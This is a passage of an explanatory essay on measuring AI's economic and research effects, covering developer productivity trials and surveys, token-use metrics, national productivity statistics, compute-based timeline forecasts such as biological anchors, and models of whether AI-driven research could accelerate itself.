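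This could hide a large effect. Suppose AI removes 90 per cent of the time from a third of a developer's work, measured by the hours it would take without AI, and 5 per cent from the rest. The true saving is 33 per cent. If the developer submits none of the tasks that AI speeds up most, the trial will find a saving of only 5 per cent. METR's selection problem was less extreme, since most developers and tasks stayed in. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) puts the overall speed-up at about 6 per cent, with a range of 5 to 25 per cent in different contexts. Accounting for the missing tasks and developers, under assumptions that deliberately favour AI, raises the overall estimate to about 20 per cent.

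Some developers also worked on something else while an agent was running, so they couldn't say how long a task had taken. Others said their finished work differed depending on whether they could use AI, for example in the number of tests or amount of documentation, so the times weren't always for equivalent work.

### Speed and value

Surveys suggest much larger gains than the trials do. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how AI had changed their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question's wording.

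Both answers can be right if AI leads people to do things they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with. Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week and AI doesn't help with 20 of them. In the other 20, the researcher uses AI to make charts and dashboards that would have taken 100 hours by hand. The week's output would have taken 120 hours without AI, a threefold gain in speed. But if the charts are worth only as much as 40 hours of the researcher's usual work, the whole week's output is worth 60 hours of that work, a 1.5-fold gain in value.

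With light, too, people began with the uses they valued most and added less important ones as the price fell. Bresnahan and Gordon point out that our great-grandparents would think many modern uses of light wasteful. Counting all lumens, or all tokens, as equally useful would therefore exaggerate the gain, although cheap light was still enormously valuable.

The survey may also overstate the gain in value. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed replied, and those who like AI may have been more likely to reply. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see public results for two of them and was confident that both had overstated the change.

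### Tokenmaxxing

Some companies measured how many tokens their staff used rather than the value of the work, which is difficult to measure. Employees called the resulting behaviour "tokenmaxxing". Meta held an internal competition that rewarded token use, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and NVIDIA's Jensen Huang said that something was wrong if an engineer on $500,000 a year wasn't using $250,000 worth of tokens.

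Staff soon learned to raise their token counts. A Microsoft engineer told The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* about asking AI questions that the documentation already answered, to avoid being noticed for using too little AI. This was ten times slower than reading the documentation but used plenty of tokens. DORA, a research programme on software delivery, warns that token use stops measuring work once it becomes a target. Engineers at two companies also told The Pragmatic Engineer that token bills had grown about tenfold in six months.

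A widely repeated claim is that using ten times the tokens produces only twice the output. It comes from *Is "tokenmaxxing" cost effective?* (2026) by Jellyfish, a company that sells software for tracking engineering teams. Jellyfish studied 12,000 developers at 200 companies in the first quarter of 2026 and counted merged pull requests, which are changes to a program that the team has accepted. It could match token use to pull requests for about 7,500 of the developers. The median developer used about 7 million tokens per pull request, and the top tenth used 69 million.

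The tenfold figure in the original is therefore for tokens *per pull request*, not total tokens. If the heaviest users also finished twice as many pull requests as the median developer, they used about 20 times as many tokens in total. The common version of the claim resembles a later one based on about 300,000 developers. WorkOS reports that the top tenth of engineers in that group were about twice as productive as the median and used ten times the tokens.

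Jellyfish's comparison by spending is even more lopsided:

| Developers, by token spending | Tokens bought in the quarter | Merged pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom fifth | about $3 | 11 |
| Top fifth | $1,822 | 23 |

Jellyfish's figures don't establish its conclusion that extreme use isn't cost-effective. The top fifth spent about $1,819 more and merged 12 more pull requests, or roughly $150 for each extra one. A developer who works 500 hours in a quarter and merges 11 pull requests spends about 45 hours on each. If the tokens produced the extra pull requests, and these were as useful as the rest, $150 each would be far less than the cost of 45 hours of a developer's time.

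Both conditions are doubtful. Productive developers may use more tokens because they have more work in progress, and heavy users may split the same work into smaller pull requests. DORA also warns that people trying to maximise output may accept poor code that somebody has to repair later. Jellyfish's data do show that token use is a bad measure of output, since spending differed 600-fold between groups whose output differed about twofold.

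### Productivity in the wider economy

If AI is making workers much more productive, national statistics should eventually show it. The usual measure is labour productivity, or output per hour of work. Economists also calculate total factor productivity, which is what remains after allowing for the buildings, machines and software that people work with. The two are related by

growth in labour productivity = growth in total factor productivity + capital's share of income × growth in capital per hour worked

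Capital's share of income is about a third. If companies buy enough computers to raise capital per hour worked by 3 per cent, labour productivity rises by about 1 per cent, even if nobody has found a better way of working.

Fortune (2026) reported in May that US labour productivity has grown well in recent years, but total factor productivity has been weak since a surge after the pandemic. Federal Reserve researchers think individuals may be working faster without the workforce as a whole becoming more efficient. They compare this to the mid-1990s, when labour productivity also accelerated first. If the pattern repeats, a larger AI boom may follow, though one earlier example is weak evidence for a forecast.

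Company executives believe AI has already brought gains. In an Atlanta Fed survey of about 750 of them, the reported gains were larger than researchers could find in measures such as revenue, according to Fortune. The Atlanta Fed attributes the difference to a delay before extra output appears in company accounts. METR's first trial suggests another explanation, that people overestimate how much AI helps them.

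The Economic Innovation Group (2026) reasons that if AI is already raising productivity, growth should have picked up more in information, finance and professional services, which use it most, than in mining, construction and hospitality. Stephen Brown of Capital Economics, quoted in Ma (2026), concludes that AI is making "a large contribution to productivity growth". He points to information and communication technology, where output rose in the third quarter of 2025 while employment fell. But this industry also sells AI, so its output can grow because customers are buying AI products, even if AI doesn't make its own staff more productive.

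CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* is more sceptical. Labour productivity has been growing at about 2.5 per cent a year, but CSIS argues that this no longer looks like a technology boom once the figures are adjusted for changes in working hours, or for how intensively companies use their staff and equipment.

The economist Jason Furman reached a similar view in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, published in November 2026. He calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". He estimates that building data centres has raised US GDP by about 0.3 per cent so far, or 0.6 per cent together with the accompanying stock market boom. Much of the money is spent on imports, which add nothing to American output. The 0.6 per cent measures the effect of AI spending and rising share prices, so it would be the same this year even if the finished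 data centres never did any useful work.

### Benefits that nobody pays for

GDP statistics could also miss part of what AI does for people. Statisticians value most goods at the price buyers pay, and many people pay nothing for a chatbot. RAND notes that GDP largely overlooks what consumers gain from free services. GDP can even fall when consumers gain. If someone who used to pay a translator $100 now gets an equally good translation free, household spending on translation drops by $100, although the person still has the translation and keeps the money.

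Economists can try to value free services by asking how much money people would want in return for giving them up. The answers can be unreliable. In METR's survey, the median respondent would have given up 29 per cent of their salary to keep AI tools for a month, but some named more than their whole salary. Also, most of the value of the tools employees use at work goes to their employer.

Free services were common long before chatbots, so GDP was already missing some benefits when search engines and online maps appeared. AI raises true growth relative to official growth only if the uncounted benefits are now growing faster than before. The uncounted benefits of free services also can't explain weak productivity figures for businesses. A company that gets more done with AI either sells more or needs fewer hours of work, and the statistics include both. The main exception is a company that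 uses AI to improve its product without raising the price, because price indexes often miss improvements in quality, as they did with light.

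## Which measures serve which forecasts

Productivity statistics describe what AI has already done, but forecasters want to know what it will do next. The most influential forecast of the early 2020s started from a count of computing operations.

### Forecasts anchored on the brain

Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, wanted to know when AI might match human abilities. To help answer this, Carlsmith (2020) asked in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* how many FLOP/s would be enough to do what a brain does. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and gave most weight to estimates of the computing speed needed to model the brain's mechanisms. Those estimates ranged from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

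Counting synapses, the connections between neurons, gives roughly the same range. A brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ of them, and each passes a signal 0.1 to 2 times a second, for a total of 10¹³ to 2 × 10¹⁵ signals per second. At 1 to 50 operations per signal, that is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s was more likely than not enough to match the human brain, given the right software, and that there was less than a 10 per cent chance that more than 10²¹ was needed. NVIDIA rates a single H100 at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers, so by this estimate a chip that now rents for about $3 an hour is probably fast enough.

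Carlsmith didn't claim that such a chip would think like a person. The estimate assumes ample memory and bandwidth, and Carlsmith warned that FLOP/s often isn't the bottleneck. Storing the connections in one researcher's brain simulation would have taken 10,000 terabytes, the combined memory of 125,000 H100s, so the program had to regenerate the connections at every step.

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, used Carlsmith's work to estimate the computation needed to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The main formula is

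training FLOP = FLOP per second of experience × seconds per example × number of examples

Cotra assumed the model would run at about 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, ten times the central estimate for a brain. The number of examples depends on the model's size. The length of an example, which Cotra calls the effective horizon, is roughly how long the model has to act before it can learn whether it did well. This length was Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty. With 10¹⁵ examples, a round number that roughly reproduces Cotra's results, training takes 10³¹ FLOP if each example lasts a second and 10³⁸ FLOP if each lasts four months.

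Cotra combined this approach with three others and gave each a weight:

| Assumption about training | Weight |
|---|---|
| It takes an amount based on what one brain computes while growing up | 5% |
| Examples last seconds or minutes | 20% |
| The model has about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Examples last from hours to years | 45% |
| It takes as much as evolution did | 10% |
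| It takes more than any of these | 10% |

To estimate the computation performed over evolution, Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time and that a typical one had a nervous system like a tiny worm's, performing 10⁴ FLOP/s. Over a billion years, or about 10¹⁶ seconds, that comes to 10⁴¹ FLOP. Cotra ruled out totals below 10²³ FLOP because companies had already trained models with that much computation, and those models had not been transformative.

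The last step projected when a developer could afford the required computation. The forecast gave a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, and its central dates were in the 2050s.

### What the forecast got wrong

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026) compares the assumptions in Cotra's Bio Anchors forecast with later data from Epoch AI. Cotra had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Spending on AI and the price of computation were close to the forecast. The main error was in algorithmic progress, which Cotra estimated at about 1.3-fold a year and Epoch AI at 3-fold.

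Cotra relied mostly on one study of image classifiers and assumed that progress on transformative AI would be even slower. Cotra also wrote that algorithmic progress was the least researched part of the model.

An error in the growth rate can shift a forecast more than a larger error in the target. Suppose transformative AI needs a trillion times the effective compute of the best model of 2020. If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, developers reach that target in about 22 years, around 2042. If it grows 10.7-fold a year, they reach it in under 12 years, around 2032. Raising the target tenfold would delay the 2032 date by only about a year.

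When another analyst put Epoch AI's growth rates into a 2023 update of Cotra's model, the predicted date for human-level AI moved to 2030. Astral Codex Ten counts this as partial vindication, because correcting one or two numbers was enough to make the model match current opinion. But current opinion is also a forecast, and many of the people who hold it have looked at the same trends. The model's growth rates have now been tested, but its estimate of how much computation human-level AI requires has not.

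In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky accepts most of the specific criticisms of the method but defends its more modest use for setting rough limits on the plausible dates. The method's estimates range from the computation in one lifetime's learning to that in the whole of evolution, so it is better suited to setting limits than to choosing a year.

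### Why forecasters still start from compute

Cotra's success in forecasting spending and prices shows the main advantage of compute as a forecasting measure. Companies order chips, build factories and arrange power supplies years before a model trains on them, so forecasters can estimate part of future compute from contracts and construction sites. Better algorithms cannot be ordered in advance, so forecasters lack this kind of evidence for them. They also could not have learned from orders that the best score on the Remote Labor Index, a test based on real freelance projects, would rise from 2.5 to 41.3 per cent in 13 months.

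Forecasters can also check a compute forecast against a long record. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) predicts how many models will exceed various training-compute thresholds up to 2028. For thresholds defined relative to the largest model at the time, its 90 per cent intervals contained every past value. This match is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be, because one of the method's key parameters came from the same history. The count is also less complete for models far below the frontier, since its database covers only notable models.

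Compute is a good basis for forecasting the size of training runs, the demand for electricity or the number of models that will exceed a legal compute threshold. To forecast what models will be able to do, an analyst also needs an estimate of the rate of algorithmic progress, which AI itself may now be changing.

### Could AI research speed itself up?

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) models what happens when AI does part of the research that improves AI, and asks whether progress could keep accelerating through better software alone, without additional chips or human researchers.

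Earlier models often treated research effort as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers could replace any strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible, because it implies that enough first-year computer science students would together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's model separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of research it does on those tasks per unit of compute.

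Take a laboratory with 100 human researchers and enough chips to do the work of another 100. Research requires many kinds of task, and extra work on one kind only partly makes up for a shortage of another. With a convenient value for how far one task can replace another, Tadepalli's formula becomes

research output = 1 ÷ (a² ÷ X + (1 − a)² ÷ L)

where a is the share of tasks AI can do, L is the number of human researchers and X is the number of researchers that the chips are worth. Output can't exceed L + X, so once AI can do more than a share X ÷ (L + X) of the tasks, output simply stays at L + X.

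| Research output, in researchers | Chips worth 100 researchers | Chips worth 10,000 researchers |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do 50% of tasks | 200 | 396 |
| AI can do 90% of tasks | 200 | 5,525 |

If the AI can still do only half the tasks, making it 100 times as efficient less than doubles output, because 100 people have to do the other half. Even unlimited compute would raise output only to 400. Making the AI more capable but no more efficient adds nothing here, because the chips were already fully used and would only spread the same work over more tasks. Making both improvements raises output 28-fold.

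Acceleration is harder to achieve than a single jump in output, because each improvement takes more research than the last. In Tadepalli's model, progress keeps accelerating only if each doubling of cumulative research more than doubles both the amount of research that AI can supply and the ceiling set by the tasks that only people can do. In the example, that ceiling rises from 400 to 10,000 when AI's share goes from 50 to 90 per cent. Tadepalli calls the number of times each quantity doubles its "returns", and both returns must exceed one.

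Efficiency returns are the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research staff. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency rises about 2.5-fold a year and staff numbers about 2.4-fold. On a natural logarithmic scale, these growth rates are 0.92 and 0.86 a year, so efficiency returns are 1.07.

Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli infers capability from METR's time horizons. The model assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer. Based on the lengths of 96 METR tasks, each doubling of the horizon then automates about 60 per cent of the work that was still left to people. The returns are

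capability returns = k × s × h ÷ ((1 − σ) × r)

where h is the growth rate of the time horizon (1.93), s is the share of that growth due to software (0.46), k describes how quickly long tasks become rare (1.31), σ is how easily one task replaces another (0.61) and r is the growth rate of research staff. Before rounding the inputs, the result is 3.45.

| | Baseline | 95% interval | Share of simulations above one |
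|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both at once | | | 49% |

Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the range of published estimates, and 49 per cent of them produced a self-sustaining acceleration. Tadepalli warns that 49 per cent is not the probability of such an acceleration. The median capability returns in the simulations were 2.01, well below the baseline, because the ranges for some inputs extend further in the unfavourable direction.

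A firmer result is that efficiency is probably the bottleneck, since its returns were the lower of the two in 80 per cent of simulations. The rate of efficiency progress is also the largest source of uncertainty. Knowing this rate exactly would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether acceleration occurs, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove 24 per cent. None of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency rates accelerated, compared with 85 per cent of those with the fastest fifth.

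The baseline of 1.07 is an average of widely different estimates. The efficiency returns would be about 1.4 using only the estimate from falling prices for a fixed score on science questions, and about 0.1 using only the lowest estimate, which comes from experiments that retrained older designs. Better data on the cost of a fixed amount of work would help this forecast more than another count of chips.

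### What the model assumes

The most important omission from Tadepalli's model is compute for experiments. The model uses chips only to run AI researchers, but in practice those researchers would also need chips to test their ideas. A laboratory with a million of them might spend most of its time waiting for results. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* lists this as one of two main obstacles to such an explosion, along with the months it takes to train each new model. It argues that neither would necessarily prevent one, partly because better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for experiments and training runs.

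Tadepalli also measures past research effort by staff numbers. If the rapid growth in chips for experiments drove much of the progress, total inputs grew faster than staff, and both returns would be lower.

The assumption about time horizons is doubtful too, because GPT-5 reliably completed some tasks near its horizon and reliably failed others of similar length. METR's tasks may also be easier to automate than the parts of research that call for judgement.

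Other assumptions could make the model's forecasts too conservative. It assumes that people always do some of the tasks, so it can't describe fully automated research. It also treats AI that can choose research directions better than any person only as a gain in efficiency, so it leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman judgement.

### Getting more from each experiment

A researcher who chooses experiments well can partly make up for a shortage of chips to run them on. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill on eight open-ended AI research tasks, such as choosing training data for a language model. The model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, but a separate AI agent wrote and ran all the code. Each attempt could use one H100 for up to 40 hours. At least two human experts tried each task under the same conditions, and their best result became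 the baseline.

The score is a compute multiplier, so a researcher who scores two matches the expert's result in half the computing time. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 (95 per cent interval 1.15 to 4.37), which means it needed about 17 hours to get as far as the expert did in 40. Its attempts cost an average of $282, against $9,123 for the experts'. Both used the same chip for the same number of rented hours, so a count of FLOP/s would show no difference between them.

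The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. Their final scores doubled every 14.6 months throughout. Both trends can be real, because late gains on a task usually take much more compute than early ones. If scores rose with the fifth root of compute, raising a score by 10 per cent would take 1.6 times as much compute, so a small lead in the score would correspond to a large reduction in the compute needed. Extrapolating the multiplier for a year gives a 16-fold improvement, while extrapolating the final scores gives less than a twofold one.

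Jaffe and Sherburn put their faster trend into the AI Futures Model, which forecasts when AI far beyond human ability will arrive. The median date moved from mid-2030 to late 2028, and the share of simulations in which better research choices alone produced ever-faster progress rose from 51 to 88 per cent. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that the trend continues and that frontier research resembles their tasks.

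There are good reasons to doubt the resemblance. The tasks run on one chip and give quick, clear scores. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multipliers of two models roughly halved, although with so few tasks the drop could be chance. The benchmark also supplies the research problem, so it doesn't test whether a model can find one worth solving. None of the 540 submissions the researchers classified contained a newly invented component, but neither did any of the human experts' submissions, so the result reflects the tasks as much as the models.

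### Do cheap models catch up?

Forecasters also disagree about whether the best models will pull further ahead of cheap ones. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argued that returns to computing power diminish so strongly that "meek" models, those with limited computing budgets, will eventually come close to the frontier. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping group, shows that the answer depends on the measure.

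They compare a developer who spends the same amount on training every year with one whose spending grows exponentially. Both benefit from better chips and algorithms, so effective compute rises for both, but it rises faster for the big spender. Suppose it grows tenfold every year for the frontier model and tenfold every two years for the cheap one, and each tenfold increase halves the error rate:

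| Year | Frontier success rate | Cheap model's success rate | Gap (points) | Frontier task length ÷ cheap model's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68% | 68% | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 92% | 84% | 8 | 2 |
| 4 | 98% | 92% | 6 | 4 |
| 8 | 99.9% | 98% | 1.9 | 16 |

The last column models a long task as a chain of steps that must all succeed. The longest task a model can finish at a fixed success rate is then roughly proportional to one divided by its error rate per step. Although calculated from the same error rates, one column shows the cheap model catching up after year two, while another shows that it keeps falling further behind.

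Fogelson and colleagues prove that any measure with an upper limit, such as a percentage score, must eventually converge in this way. For a measure P with no upper limit that grows smoothly with compute C, the gap closes only if

P ÷ log(log C) → 0 as C grows

which means that P has to rise extraordinarily slowly. Time horizons rise much faster than that, so on that measure the gap persists.

Two software engineers illustrate the choice of measure. One checks an agent's work every few hours and wants each piece to be right. Once cheap models are right nearly every time, this engineer has little reason to pay for a frontier model. The other wants to hand over the longest possible project and will keep gaining from bigger models. Chess is similar. A cheap phone can now beat the world champion, so someone who only wants to beat people doesn't need a stronger program, even though the strongest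 programs can still improve against one another.

The distinction affects policy forecasts. If a model becomes dangerous once it can guide a novice through a particular procedure, chip restrictions only delay the point at which models that need little compute can do so. If the danger comes from being faster or better than a defender, a lead in compute can remain valuable. The Remote Labor Index's automation rate can't exceed 100 per cent, so models' scores on it will eventually converge, however valuable the best models' work becomes.

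The result applies to the long run, with no specific date. In the table, the gap grows before it shrinks, and real gaps could keep growing for years before they shrink. The result also depends on improvements in algorithms continuing to reach everyone. If frontier companies keep more of their methods secret, cheap models will take longer to catch up.

### Will adoption set the pace?

All these forecasts concern what AI will be able to do. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November 2026, that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, without assuming that this leads to superintelligence. But they see a "growing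 chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to check and its performance on open-ended ones.

Jones argues in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* that how much AI speeds up a field depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strongly the remaining tasks limit overall progress. If analysis takes two years of a ten-year drug project and AI makes it instantaneous, the project still takes eight years. A better model won't shorten the clinical trials, but a change in how companies and regulators run them might.

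The evidence on finished work mostly fits this view so far. Technical workers told METR that AI had raised their speed much more than the value of their work, and national productivity figures show no clear AI boom. Those figures lag behind events, though, and most of them reflect the use of models much weaker than the best ones of late 2026.

A serious reply starts with AI research. An AI company already has the data, the chips and staff who know the tools, and it can give an agent an experiment to run without waiting for a hospital or a ministry to reorganise. If both of Tadepalli's conditions hold there, capabilities could advance a long way while the rest of the economy is still adapting to earlier models. Much more capable agents might also make adaptation easier, because a customer could hand over a whole project instead of reorganising an office around a tool that does only part of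 it. An attacker can also use AI to break into the computers of a victim who hasn't adopted it.

This reply is strong on the speed of AI development and on misuse, but weaker on economic growth. Faster research inside an AI company doesn't shorten a drug trial, and the doubts about TasteVal's tidy tasks support Kapoor and colleagues' point about open-ended work. Accepted work and hours saved in ordinary organisations therefore deserve more weight in forecasts of employment or GDP. The measures to watch for dangerous capabilities are efficiency, research skill and the compute available for experiments.

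The two views also lead to different predictions about the near future. If capability has been the main limit, the recent jump in Remote Labor Index scores should soon lead businesses to buy much more finished work from AI. If organisations are the limit, scores will keep rising but purchases will follow slowly.
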